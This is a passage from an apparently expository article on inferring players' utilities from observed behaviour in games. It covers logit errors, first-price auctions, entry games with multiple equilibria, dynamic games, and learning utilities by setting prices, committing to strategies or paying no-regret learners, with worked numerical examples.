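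A follower with two actions shows the trade-off. Suppose one action is better by 0.5, and the leader knows *λ* and wants to estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.05. The standard statistical formula gives these sample sizes:

| Precision *λ* | How often the follower chooses the worse action | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 1,700 |
| 4 | 12% | 240 |
| 8 | 1.8% | 350 |
| 16 | 0.03% | 4,700 |
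| 32 | 0.00001% | 3.5 million |

The paper's simulations follow the same pattern. Learning was slow when followers were very careless and became unreliable when they were nearly perfect. One remedy was to change the leader's strategy whenever the follower's choices concentrated on a single action. This helped with fairly rational followers, but less so as their precision increased. All the simulated followers obeyed the logit rule, so the tests do not show how well the method would work on people.

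### If the errors can take any form

The information in a mistake depends on why the player made it. Suppose the follower chooses the better of two actions, except that one time in ten it picks between them at random. It then picks the worse action 5% of the time, whether the difference in utility is 0.01 or 0.9. An observer who applies the logit rule with *λ* = 7.6 will infer a difference of 0.39 in both cases.

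Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single normal-form game unless the observer sufficiently restricts the distribution of the errors. Requiring the errors to average zero is not enough. Suppose working is worse than shirking by 1, but the worker works 90% of the time. The model fits this behaviour if the worker overestimates the value of working by 1.1 on 90% of occasions and underestimates it by 9.9 on the rest. The errors then average zero, and working looks better exactly 90% of the time.

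A natural restriction is that the errors for all actions are drawn independently from the same distribution. Better actions must then be at least as common as worse ones, which rules out this example. But if the shape of the distribution is unknown, the observer can learn only which action is better from the frequencies. A preference for working of 0.1 or of 10 would produce the same 80% if the errors were the right size. The logit rule lets the observer infer magnitudes from frequencies because it specifies the shape of the errors, but there is little chance to test that shape with a single game.

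An observer who doubts the logit rule but believes that the players lose little by their mistakes can go back to bounding their regret. A logit worker with a precision of 1 who shirks on 20% of days gives up 1.39 on each of those days, or about 0.28 a day on average. If the observer assumes only that the worker's average regret is no more than this, the cost of effort can be anything from 2.61 to 4.35. This range includes both the logit answer of 2.61 and the Nash answer of 4, so the observer cannot choose between them from the record of this one game.

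## How data from several games narrow the answer

An observer who sees only one game may be unable to tell how careful the players are, what they want or even whether they are rivals. With data from several games, the observer can answer more of these questions, provided they know how the games differ and already know part of how the payoffs work. Both conditions hold unusually well in auctions.

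### From bids to values

In a first-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays their bid. A bidder who values the item at *v* and wins with a bid of *b* gains *v* − *b*, and the losers gain nothing. The only thing the observer doesn't know about each bidder's payoffs is therefore *v*. The observer can't assume that *v* equals the bid, because someone who bids their full value gains nothing by winning.

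Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed how to recover it. In the simplest version, *n* bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, which they know but the observer doesn't, and bid in equilibrium. The observer sees the bids from many such auctions. Let *G*(*b*) be the share of bids below *b*, and *g*(*b*) the density of bids at *b*, which is the rate at which *G* rises. A bid of *b* beats one rival with probability *G*(*b*) and all *n* − 1 rivals with probability *G*(*b*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the bidder's expected gain is

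(*v* − *b*) *G*(*b*)ⁿ⁻¹.

At the best bid, the derivative of this with respect to *b* is zero, which gives

(*v* − *b*)(*n* − 1) *g*(*b*) *G*(*b*)ⁿ⁻² = *G*(*b*)ⁿ⁻¹,

and therefore

*v* = *b* + *G*(*b*) / ((*n* − 1) *g*(*b*)).

The bids and the number of bidders determine everything on the right-hand side. The equation is the earlier condition *v* = *T*′(*b*)/*P*′(*b*), applied to an auction in which the winner pays their own bid.

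With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half their value in equilibrium. The bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so *G*(*b*) = 2*b* and *g*(*b*) = 2. The formula gives *v* = *b* + 2*b*/2 = 2*b*, which is the bidder's true value.

The observer estimates *G* and *g* from the bids and uses them to convert each bid into a value. *Structural Models of Auctions* points out that this avoids having to solve for the equilibrium bidding strategy. The method is weakest where bids are rare, because the density *g* is hard to estimate there. If the estimate of *g* is 20% too low, the estimated gap between value and bid is 25% too high. Guerre and his co-authors derived the fastest rate at which any estimator of the density of values can converge, and their method achieves it.

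The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution of values, but it needs assumptions about the bidders' utility and how they play. If the bidders are risk-averse and their utility is the square root of their gain, the same calculation halves the gap between value and bid. Someone who bids 0.3 in the two-bidder example would then have a value of 0.45 instead of 0.6, and the bids alone would not reveal which value is right. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) derives different formulas for bidders who are unsure how their rivals will bid. The bids determine a unique distribution of values under each theory of play, but the distribution differs from one theory to another.

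### Entry with more than one equilibrium

Each bid in an auction corresponds to one value, but in many other games the same payoffs can lead to any of several outcomes. The standard example is market entry, which Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss studied around 1990.

Take two firms that each decide whether to enter a series of separate markets. A firm that stays out earns nothing. A firm that enters alone earns an amount anywhere between −1 and 1, with all amounts equally likely and independent across firms and markets. Both firms know these amounts, but the observer knows only their distribution. Competition lowers firm 1's profit by *d*₁ and firm 2's by *d*₂. The true value of both is 0.4, and the observer sees the following record:

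| Outcome | Share of markets |
|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 25% |
| Only firm 1 enters | 33% |
| Only firm 2 enters | 33% |
| Both firms enter | 9% |

In 4% of the markets, each firm would earn between 0 and 0.4 if it entered alone, but neither would make a profit if both entered. Entry by either firm alone is therefore an equilibrium. (There is also a mixed equilibrium, which this example ignores.) The theory does not determine which firm enters these contested markets, so Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete.

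Bresnahan and Reiss avoided the problem by looking only at the number of entrants, which is one in either equilibrium. Both firms enter when each would earn more alone than competition costs it, so

(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)/4 = 0.09.

If the observer assumes that competition costs both firms the same, this equation gives the correct answer of 0.4. Otherwise it is one equation in two unknowns. The shares of markets that each firm enters alone give bounds, because the contested markets could all have gone to firm 1, all to firm 2, or been split between them. Here, *d*₁ can be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.47, and *d*₂ follows from the equation. An observer who assumes that firm 2 always takes the contested markets will get 0.32 and 0.47, both of which are wrong.

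Counting entrants doesn't help when the number of entrants differs between equilibria. De Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, describes an example by Boyan Jovanovic that one can read as two firms deciding whether to adopt a technology. Each firm faces a cost of adoption between 0 and 1, and adoption is worth *D* to it if the other firm also adopts, and nothing otherwise. Neither firm adopting is always an equilibrium. Both adopting is also an equilibrium if both costs are below *D*, which happens in a share *D*² of markets. If both adopt in 25% of markets, *D* could be anything from 0.5 to 1, because there may be many other markets where both could have adopted in equilibrium but neither did.

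### A variable that moves only one firm

The observer of the entry game could learn more from a variable that affects only one firm's profit. Economists call the assumption that such a variable exists an exclusion restriction. Suppose firm 2 earns more in markets close to its warehouse, while the distance to that warehouse does not affect firm 1's profit. In the closest markets, firm 2 earns 2 more than elsewhere, so it always enters. Firm 1 then only has to decide whether to enter a market that certainly contains a competitor.

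If firm 1 enters 30% of those markets, then (1 − *d*₁)/2 = 0.3, so *d*₁ = 0.4. The earlier equation then gives *d*₂ = 0.4. The observer can also work out how the firms divide the contested markets. With these costs, entry by firm 1 alone is the only equilibrium in 31% of the original markets. The observed share is 33%, and the extra 2% must come from the contested 4%, so firm 1 takes half of the contested markets.

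Tamer proved a general theorem of this kind for two firms. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, extended the idea to any finite number of players and actions, and to the probabilities with which the players select each equilibrium. They give two sets of conditions. The first requires a variable extreme enough to make each player's choice almost certain, as in the closest markets above. The second requires only variables that each affect only one player, such as a firm's own costs, but it guarantees only that no payoffs close to the true ones fit the data equally well, and distant ones might. Both sets assume that the observer knows the distribution of the unobserved part of profits.

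Variables this extreme are uncommon. De Paula mentions the distance between two airports as one that comes close. A study of US airlines by Federico Ciliberto and Tamer found that distance strongly discourages Southwest from flying a route, but slightly encourages the traditional airlines. Southwest is therefore unlikely to enter the longest routes, and the other airlines' choices there mostly reflect their own profits. But an observer who relies on extreme cases uses only a small part of the data. If 1% of markets are extreme enough, a record of 10,000 markets contains about 100 useful ones, so the estimates improve slowly as the record grows.

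Even when the data determine everything in principle, some quantities are much harder to estimate than others. In a supplement to their paper, Bajari and colleagues simulated an entry game in which a competitor lowers a firm's profit by 10. When there are three equilibria, the firms play the mixed one about 58% of the time. The table gives the average estimates over 500 simulated records of each size. Its last column shows the paper's selection parameter as a probability.

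| Markets in the record | Effect of a competitor | Standard deviation | Implied frequency of the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −9.95 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 100 | −10.02 | 0.66 | 37% |
| 400 | −10.01 | 0.50 | 51% |

Profits affect every entry decision, so 25 markets are enough to estimate a competitor's effect well. An observer can be certain that the firms played the mixed equilibrium only when it leads to a mistake, where both firms enter or neither does, and a small dataset contains few of these mistakes.

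Bajari and colleagues also applied the method to contractors deciding whether to bid on highway repairs in California. They found that the contractors were more likely to play an equilibrium if it maximised their joint profits or used mixed strategies, and less likely if another equilibrium was better for everyone. De Paula warns against assuming that such a pattern will hold after a policy change, because a new rule may draw the players' attention to a different equilibrium.

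Most of these methods also assume that the unobserved part of a firm's profit is added to the observed part. *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023) drops this assumption and requires only that competition never makes entry more attractive and that better market conditions never make it less attractive. In the paper's example, two conditions can each raise firm 2's profit, and the table gives counts per twelve markets.

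| | Neither firm enters | Both firms enter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition present | 3 | 2 |
| First condition present | 2 | 4 |
| Second condition present | 1 | 3 |

If unobserved profit were additive, the last column would imply that the first condition is worth more to firm 2, but the middle column would imply that the second is worth more, so no additive model can fit these numbers. Lazzati and colleagues fit them with a mixture of seven kinds of market, some of which respond more to one condition and some to the other. Because their assumptions are weaker, they recover only each firm's ranking of its actions, not how much more profitable one action is than another.

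### Payoffs that shift by known amounts

A tax or a bonus can also supply the missing information if the observer knows its size. Three different workers fitted the old record of the inspection game, but a bonus worth 1 unit of utility for working would lead to a different rate of inspection for each. Suppose the employer's records include a later period with such a bonus, in which inspections took place on 30% of days. Let *D* be the worker's utility from working minus that from shirking when there is an inspection, and *E* the same difference when there isn't, both without the bonus. The two periods give

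0.4*D* + 0.6*E* = 0 and 0.3(*D* + 1) + 0.7(*E* + 1) = 0.

The only solution is *D* = 6 and *E* = −4, which are the true values. The known bonus also determines the scale, because the observer can compare the worker's other incentives with it.

A small bonus would also give two independent equations, but small differences in the record would change the answer a lot. With a bonus of 0.1, inspections take place on 39% of days in equilibrium. If the observer's finite record shows 38%, the equations give 3 and −2, half the true values. If it shows 40%, the equations have no solution.

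Ziani and colleagues allow for unknown changes as well as known ones. In *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, the observer sees equilibria of several versions of one underlying game *G*. Version *k* has the payoffs

*G* + *t*ₖ + *e*ₖ,

where *t*ₖ is a known change, such as a tax, and *e*ₖ is an unknown one. The observer assumes only that the unknown changes are small, for example, that none exceeds *δ* in any cell. The observer needs no probability distribution for them and no theory of which equilibrium the players select.

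A game fits if some unknown changes within the limit make each observed distribution of play a correlated equilibrium of the corresponding version of the game. These conditions are linear in the payoffs and the unknown changes together, so the games that fit form a convex set. A computer can quickly find the set's diameter, which measures the remaining ambiguity. A constant game fits any data if there are no known changes, but a large enough known change rules it out. For example, a worker who was indifferent between working and shirking, whatever the inspector did, would never shirk after a large enough bonus for working.

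When the observer knows the players' average payoffs instead of the changes *t*ₖ, and has as many independent equilibria as the table has cells, the unknown changes still limit the accuracy of recovery. Let *Q* be a square matrix with one of these equilibria in each row. If no unknown change exceeds *δ*, the error in each recovered payoff is at most

2‖*Q*⁻¹‖*δ*,

where ‖*Q*⁻¹‖ measures how sensitive the solution is to small errors and becomes very large when the rows are nearly the same. Ziani and colleagues show with an example that the error can really grow in this way. Four equilibria of a two-by-two game each put a probability of 0.26 on a different cell and slightly less than 0.25 on the other three. With unknown changes of up to 0.02, the same record fits a game in which a player gets nothing in any cell, and one in which that player gains or loses 1 depending on the opponent's action.

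When the observer knows most of the payoff structure, a few observations can be enough to estimate the rest. Ziani and colleagues simulated ten firms that chose how much of the same product to sell. The observer knew how the price depended on total sales, so each firm's unit cost followed from the price and its own quantity. Small random changes in costs were the only source of error. With one observed equilibrium, the diameter was about a third of the typical unit cost. It fell to about 3% with ten equilibria and below 1% with a hundred. In the earlier example of quantity competition, no amount of data could separate costs from demand, because the observer knew neither.

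### When today's choice affects tomorrow

Firms often consider the future as well as today's profit. An airline might open an unprofitable route because it values being established there next year. Its choices then reflect both current payoffs and the value of future situations, which creates a new ambiguity about how much each contributed.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study this problem in games with a finite number of states. The state might be the level of demand on a route and which airlines flew it in the previous quarter. The firm's payoff in each period depends on the state *x*, its own action *a* and its rivals' actions *b*. A transition law *P*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*, *b*) gives the probability that the next state is *x*′, and the firm values a unit of profit in the next period at *β* < 1 units today. The observer knows *β* and the distribution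 of the firm's random private shocks, and can therefore infer from how often the firm chooses each action how much more it values one action than another, as in the logit rule.

Now give every state *x* an arbitrary number *h*(*x*), and add to the firm's payoff

*h*(*x*) − *β* Σ *P*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*, *b*) *h*(*x*′), summed over next states *x*′.

This transformation does not change any choice. Suppose *β* is 0.9 and *h* is 10 in busy markets and 0 in quiet ones. The firm then receives 10 in every period that starts in a busy market, but it pays 9 in advance if its action makes a busy market certain next period, or 4.5 if the action gives an even chance of one. Since 10 in the next period is worth 9 today, the payment offsets the expected gain, and the actions remain as attractive relative to one another as before. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this transformation for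 a single decision-maker in 1999. It is a standard source of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour in sequential decisions.

With *M* states, the transformation has *M* dimensions, one of which just adds a constant to every payoff. Watching the firm face different rivals does not remove the other *M* − 1, since the transformation works however the rivals behave. If payoffs are otherwise unrestricted, the observer needs data from at least two environments with different transition laws, because the payment that cancels out under one law does not generally cancel out under another.

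The rivals' behaviour causes a separate problem. Part of the firm's payoff may depend on the state and the rivals' actions but not on the firm's own action. This part can affect the firm's choice only by making the firm prefer to be in one state rather than another later on. If its average under the rivals' policy (their action probabilities in each state) is the same in every state, it has no effect on the firm's behaviour.

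Let *K* be the number of independent ways in which the rivals' actions can enter the payoff, counting the constant. Such a component then has *MK* unknown numbers. It remains hidden under one policy if its averages in the *M* states are equal, which is *M* − 1 equations. With *r* policies there are (*M* − 1)*r* equations, so at least *MK* − (*M* − 1)*r* dimensions remain hidden. Behaviour never reveals a constant added to all payoffs, so one hidden dimension is unavoidable. To reduce the number to one, the observer needs at least

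⌈(*MK* − 1)/(*M* − 1)⌉

different policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. Liu and Lin prove that two suitable transition laws and this number of suitable policies are enough to recover every payoff up to a constant.

The smallest case has two states and one rival, who is either in the market or out. The rival's action can affect the payoff in any way, so *K* = 2, and the formula gives three policies. To see why two may not be enough, suppose we add 1 to the firm's payoff in state A when the rival is in and subtract 1 when it is out, and do the same with 0.5 in state B. The table shows the average change in payoff in each state under three policies.

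| Policy | Rival is in, state A | Rival is in, state B | Average change, state A | Average change, state B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first two policies raise the value of both states equally, so they give the firm no new reason to prefer either. An observer who has seen only these policies cannot tell whether the change is part of the firm's payoff. The third policy raises the value of state A more, so the firm will do more to reach state A if its actions affect which state occurs.

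In a one-shot game, no equilibrium reveals the part of a player's payoff that depends only on the other players' actions. A dynamic game can reveal more because a firm's action today can affect how its rivals behave tomorrow. How hard the firm tries to reach states where rivals usually stay away shows how much it values their absence.

Assumptions about the payoff can reduce the number of policies needed. With five rivals and at least 32 states, unrestricted payoffs require 33 policies. If each rival's presence adds or subtracts its own amount, seven are enough. In that case one transition law can also suffice, though it may require more policies.

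### Identified but not measurable

These counts assume that the observer knows the firms' behaviour exactly. In that case, a rival who enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in different environments can provide as many independent equations as one whose behaviour changes a lot. In real data, sampling error would obscure such small differences.

Liu and Lin calculate how quickly the information disappears as the rivals' observed policies approach a common baseline. Their distance from that baseline is *η*. The signal about a single rival's effect shrinks at least in proportion to *η*. If the payoff depends on two rivals being present together, the signal shrinks at least as fast as *η*², because the rivals randomise independently and so their joint probability is a product. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the signal. If the rivals' behaviour varies a tenth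 as much, the observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure one rival's effect and about 10,000 times as much to measure a joint effect. Adding more transition laws does not improve these rates.

Liu and Lin simulated 2,000 markets with one rival. The table gives lower bounds on the widths of 95% confidence intervals for the best-measured payoff of each kind.

| Size of policy variation *η* | Payoff that ignores the rival | Payoff that depends on the rival |
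|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 8.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The payoffs are identified in every row. Identification only means that a perfect record would determine them.

Airline data show that the difference can be serious. Liu and Lin examined American Airlines' decisions to fly 241 US routes between 2016 and 2019, with Southwest as the rival. They divided the 2,204 observations into six groups by period and distance, and used twelve states. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so its behaviour varied little.

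When payoffs could depend on Southwest's actions in any way, the data gave 42 independent equations for 48 unknowns, so only some of the payoffs that depend on Southwest were identified. Even the best-measured of these had a 95% interval 52.7 logit units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 in the same units. The data could not reject the hypothesis that Southwest's presence made no difference to American's payoffs.

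Narrowing the interval to the range of observed behaviour would take roughly 35 times as much information. The situation is probably worse than this, because the method assumes that American's payoffs were the same in all six groups, but jet fuel cost 36% more in the second half of the period. Some of the variation in Southwest's behaviour was sampling noise, since half of the group-and-state combinations contained eight observations or fewer. Liu and Lin divided the data in four other ways, and in three of them the variation was no larger than noise alone could produce.

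## Learning utilities by changing the incentives

Liu and Lin could barely measure how Southwest affected American Airlines, because Southwest's behaviour hardly varied. An observer who controls some of the players' incentives can create useful variation by changing them. Learning utilities this way is called active inference. A shop can change its prices, an inspector can commit publicly to how often inspections will happen, and an outside party can pay people for particular actions.

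### Setting the prices

A seller who chooses the prices can narrow the shopper's ratio of values further than the interval [1.2, 2], which was the best the forecaster could do after seeing only two prices. The seller keeps the price of the second good at 1 and charges 1.6, the midpoint, for the first. If the shopper buys the first good, the ratio is at least 1.6, and if not, it is at most 1.6, so the interval halves. After ten purchases, with the price set to the new midpoint each time, the interval's width is 0.8/2¹⁰, or about 0.0008, so the seller knows the ratio to within 0.001. With prices drawn at random between 1 and 2, that precision would typically take about 2,500 purchases.

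Balcan and colleagues extend this to many goods and to exact recovery. Their seller compares one pair of goods at a time by making everything else unaffordable, and sets the shopper's budget so low that only the preferred good of the pair sells. If the values are fractions whose numerators and denominators have at most *b* binary digits, two different ratios cannot be arbitrarily close, so the halving eventually leaves one candidate. For ten goods and ten-digit fractions, the algorithm allows about 360 questions. The number depends heavily on the form of the utility function:

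| Utility function over *d* goods | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Linear | Of order *bd* |
| Diminishing returns, with up to *k* steps per good | Of order *bkd* |
| Constant elasticity of substitution | 2 |
| Fixed proportions | 1 |

A linear shopper's answer is little more than a yes or no. A shopper with constant elasticity of substitution, whose utility is (Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*) with *ρ* < 1, buys some of everything, and the quantities satisfy

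*a*ⱼ/*a*₁ = (*p*ⱼ/*p*₁)(*x*ⱼ/*x*₁)^(1−*ρ*).

Suppose the shopper buys equal amounts of two goods when both cost 1, and a quarter as much of the second as of the first when the second's price rises to 2. The first purchase shows that the two weights are equal. The second gives 1 = 2 × (1/4)^(1−*ρ*), so *ρ* = 0.5. Two purchases are enough to find the weights and *ρ* however many goods there are, but only if the shopper has a utility function of this form.

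Sellers usually want profit and may not need to learn the shopper's whole utility function. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014) considers a seller who can change prices, up to some maximum, but not the shopper's budget. The seller starts with every price at the maximum and lowers the price of each unsold good until the shopper switches to it. For a linear shopper, the number of price lists the seller must try grows only in proportion to the number of goods. If a good is so attractive that the shopper buys it at any permitted price, the seller can't learn its exact value but doesn't need it to set the best prices.

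Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, show that a seller can find nearly optimal prices without recovering the utility function at all. In their simplest example, *x* units of a good are worth √*x* to the buyer and cost the seller *x* to make. At a price of *p* the buyer takes 1/(4*p*²) units, so the profit is

1/(4*p*) − 1/(4*p*²).

This function is not concave in the price, so standard search methods are not guaranteed to find its maximum. But the buyer takes *x* units when the price is 1/(2√*x*), so the profit as a function of quantity is √*x*/2 − *x*, which is concave. It is highest at *x* = 1/16, where the price is 2.

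The seller therefore searches over quantities, although it can only set prices. To test a quantity, it raises the price of any good the buyer takes too much of and lowers the price of any good the buyer takes too little of, until the buyer chooses that quantity. For example, suppose the seller is aiming for 0.0625 units. At a price of 1 the buyer takes 0.25, so the seller raises the price. At a price of 3 the buyer takes only 0.028, so the seller lowers it. The number of purchases needed grows polynomially with the number of goods and the required accuracy.

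By the end, the seller has learned how much an extra unit is worth to the buyer at the quantities it tested, but may know nothing about other quantities. The method requires that the value of extra units fall fast enough for demand to respond smoothly to prices, which excludes buyers with linear utilities, and that profit be concave in the quantities. Roth and colleagues show that many standard utility functions meet these conditions. They use the same approach to set road tolls when the authority does not know how traffic affects travel times.

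### Announcing a strategy first

In a game, an observer who is also a player can learn by committing to a strategy and watching the reply. Suppose the inspector announces an inspection probability *q*, and the worker believes it and responds as well as possible. The worker works when *q* = 0.5 but shirks when *q* = 0.25 or 0.375. Repeatedly halving the remaining interval leads to the switching point, *q* = 0.4.

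The equilibrium record already showed that the worker is indifferent at 40%. The experiment also shows the direction of the preference. A worker who preferred to shirk when inspected would have switched the other way, so the inspector can now rule out that possibility without appealing to common sense. The scale of the utilities is still unknown.

The inspector can also use the answer to raise its payoff from 2 in equilibrium to about 4.2. If it announces an inspection probability just above 0.4, the worker will work every day.

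*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) studied this kind of learning for general games. As *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) explains, the leader's mixed strategies divide into regions, one for each reply by the follower. The regions have flat boundaries because the follower's expected utility is linear in the leader's probabilities. A binary search along the line between two strategies that get different replies finds a point on a boundary, and enough such points determine the boundary.

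The leader first has to find every region that matters. If a region takes up a millionth of the strategy space, a random try has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. In *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out that this makes the 2009 algorithm highly inefficient in some games. They prove that their own algorithm is essentially as good as possible, although it too needs exponentially many questions in the worst case.

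Using the structure of a game can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. In security games, where a defender divides its resources among *n* targets and an attacker chooses one, Peng and colleagues reduce the number from order *n*^6.5 to order *n*³, for a given precision of the payoffs. With twenty targets, that is a factor of about 36,000, ignoring constants. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024) found in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* that algorithms may use exponentially many samples if they ignore the fact that a leader can state its probabilities only to finitely many digits.

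### A follower who learns slowly

These methods assume that the follower responds to each announcement straight away. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove that if the leader knows only that the follower is a no-regret learner, no method lets the leader do nearly as well in every game as it would with the best commitment.

The proof needs only two games, and the leader knows it is playing one of them. With the proof's small constant set to 0.1, the utilities are as follows.

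| Leader's row, follower's column | Leader | Follower, game 1 | Follower, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1 the follower always prefers column 2, so the leader should always choose row 2 and get a payoff of 0.1. In game 2 the follower wants to match the leader. The leader can make column 1 the follower's best reply by choosing row 1 slightly more than half the time, which gives the leader a payoff of almost 0.5.

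The leader has to try row 1 to find out which game it is in. But each trial lowers its payoff by 0.1 in game 1, so a leader who does nearly as well as possible in that game can try row 1 in only a vanishing share of rounds. A patient follower in game 2 can ignore those trials, keep choosing column 2, and still have its average regret tend to zero. The leader then sees the same behaviour in both games and earns about 0.1 in game 2 instead of 0.5.

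The leader has difficulty because it does not know how patient the follower is. If it knew a limit on the follower's total regret that was small compared with the number of rounds, it could start by choosing row 1 until no such follower could keep ignoring that choice. Knowing the learning rule helps even more. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that halving works for followers with two actions who always adjust towards a better reply to the leader's last strategy. If a follower instead adjusts its probabilities by a known formula with a known step size, the leader can infer the utilities from the size of each adjustment. For example, suppose the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities changes by the step size times the difference in their utilities. With a step size of 0.1, a change of 0.03 then means a utility difference of 0.3.

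### Why halving fails with payments too

Zhang and colleagues let the observer change the players' incentives. Their observer, called the principal, does not play the game but can watch the players, send them private signals and pay them for their actions. In each round, the principal sets a payment for every action, the players choose their actions before seeing the payments, and each player receives its utility plus the payment.

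All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and payments never need to exceed 2. The players may use any learning procedure whose regret stays below *C*√*T* in a game of *T* rounds, for some constant *C*. The leader in the last example lacked this kind of limit on patience.

Suppose a single player chooses between two actions, A and B. Only the difference between their utilities affects behaviour, so we can shift the utilities to average zero, say 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A natural way to learn the difference is to offer a payment for choosing B and use binary search to find the payment at which the player switches, which should be 1.

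This fails if the player remembers past earnings. Suppose the principal pays 1.5 for B for a hundred rounds. B is then worth 0.5 more than A in each round and builds up a lead of 50. If the principal then lowers the payment to 0.75, A becomes better by 0.25 a round, but a player who chooses the action with the higher total so far will stay with B for another 200 rounds. A principal who watches for only a hundred of them will conclude that 0.75 is enough to make B attractive, and will permanently rule out the true difference of 1.

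Lin and Chen (2024) explain in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that a no-regret player approximates a best reply only while the principal's strategy stays fixed, because the player's payoff is compared with that of a single action used throughout. A player with negative regret is even less constrained. If its total payoff exceeds that of every fixed action by 50, it can behave arbitrarily for about 50 rounds without breaking the no-regret condition.

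### Payments that cancel the utilities

Instead of looking for the payment at which the player switches, Zhang and colleagues have the principal act as if it wanted the player to earn as little as possible. The payments for the *m* actions must add up to *m*, and each must lie between 0 and 2. With payments *p* and a mixed strategy *x*, the player earns

Σ (*u*(*a*) + *p*(*a*)) *x*(*a*), summed over actions *a*.

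The player wants this to be large and the principal wants it to be small, so they play a zero-sum game. The principal's best choice is *p*(*a*) = 1 − *u*(*a*), which makes every action worth exactly 1. The actions' values always total *m*, so under any other permitted payments some action is worth more than 1, and the player could choose it. The solution therefore reveals the utilities. In the example, the payments are 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

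The principal can approach this solution without knowing *u*. When two no-regret players meet in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, so the principal only needs a no-regret procedure of its own. It uses gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the player's earnings fastest. Raising the payment for an action by a small amount raises the player's earnings by that amount times the probability of the action. The direction of the step therefore depends only on what the player did:

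1. Start with a payment of 1 for every action.
2. After each round, reduce each action's payment by *η* times the probability with which the player chose it, where *η* = √(*m*/*T*).
3. Move to the nearest payments that lie between 0 and 2 and add up to *m*.
4. After *T* rounds, average the payments. The estimated utilities are the negatives of these averages, up to a constant.

With two actions and 200 rounds, *η* is 0.1. Each time the player chooses A, the payment for A falls by 0.05 and the payment for B rises by 0.05. Suppose the player always chooses the action with the higher total so far, and switches when the totals are equal.

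| Round | Payment for A | Payment for B | Player chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A |
| 11 | 0.50 | 1.50 | A |
| 21 | 0.00 | 2.00 | A |
| 22 | 0.00 | 2.00 | B |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.50 | B |
| 42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | B |

By round 11 the payments exactly cancel the utilities, but A is still ahead on past earnings, so the player continues to choose it. The payments overshoot until B catches up, and then they swing back. They never settle, but they average exactly 0.5 and 1.5 over the 42 rounds. After 200 rounds, partway through another swing, the averages are 0.52 and 1.48. The halving method fails when the player has memory, because one misleading answer permanently rules out the true value, whereas here the effects of memory average out.

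Zhang and colleagues prove that for any learning procedure with the assumed regret, the utilities are accurate to within *ε* after a number of rounds of order

(*m*³ + *C*²*m*²)/*ε*².

For two actions, *C* = 1 and *ε* = 0.01, this is about 120,000 rounds, leaving out constants. The example needed far fewer because the player's regret was close to zero. The theorem also has to cover players who incur as much regret as allowed, in whatever way most hinders learning their utilities.

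### One player at a time

With several players, each player's earnings depend on what the others do, so the principal has to keep the others' actions fixed while it studies one player. It sends each of the others a signal naming an action and pays 2 for obeying. Since utilities differ by at most 1, obeying is always better by at least 1, so they soon obey almost all the time. The principal sends the remaining player a special signal meaning that its utilities are under study, and runs the single-player procedure on it. The principal repeats this for every player and every combination of the others' actions.

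The worker and the inspector need four runs. Measuring the worker's utilities in units of 10 and the inspector's in units of 15 puts both in the required range.

| Player under study | Other player's instructions | Average payments in the limit | Difference recovered, in the original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Inspect | Work 0.70, shirk 1.30 | Working better by 6 |
| Worker | Do not inspect | Work 1.20, shirk 0.80 | Shirking better by 4 |
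| Inspector | Work | Inspect 1.07, do not 0.93 | Not inspecting better by 2 |
| Inspector | Shirk | Inspect 0.73, do not 1.27 | Inspecting better by 8 |

A single equilibrium gave one equation for the worker's two differences. Using payments, the principal can recover both, with the right signs and on a scale set by the known size of the payments. Announcing inspection rates could not have provided that scale.

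Signals also mark the runs as separate for the players. Without them, a player could build up large negative regret while the principal was studying another player, then behave arbitrarily when its turn came. The proof therefore assumes that players have low regret for each signal separately, as they would if they treated every signal as a new learning problem. Whether people do this is an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much a principal could learn about several players from payments alone.

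### Rounds and money

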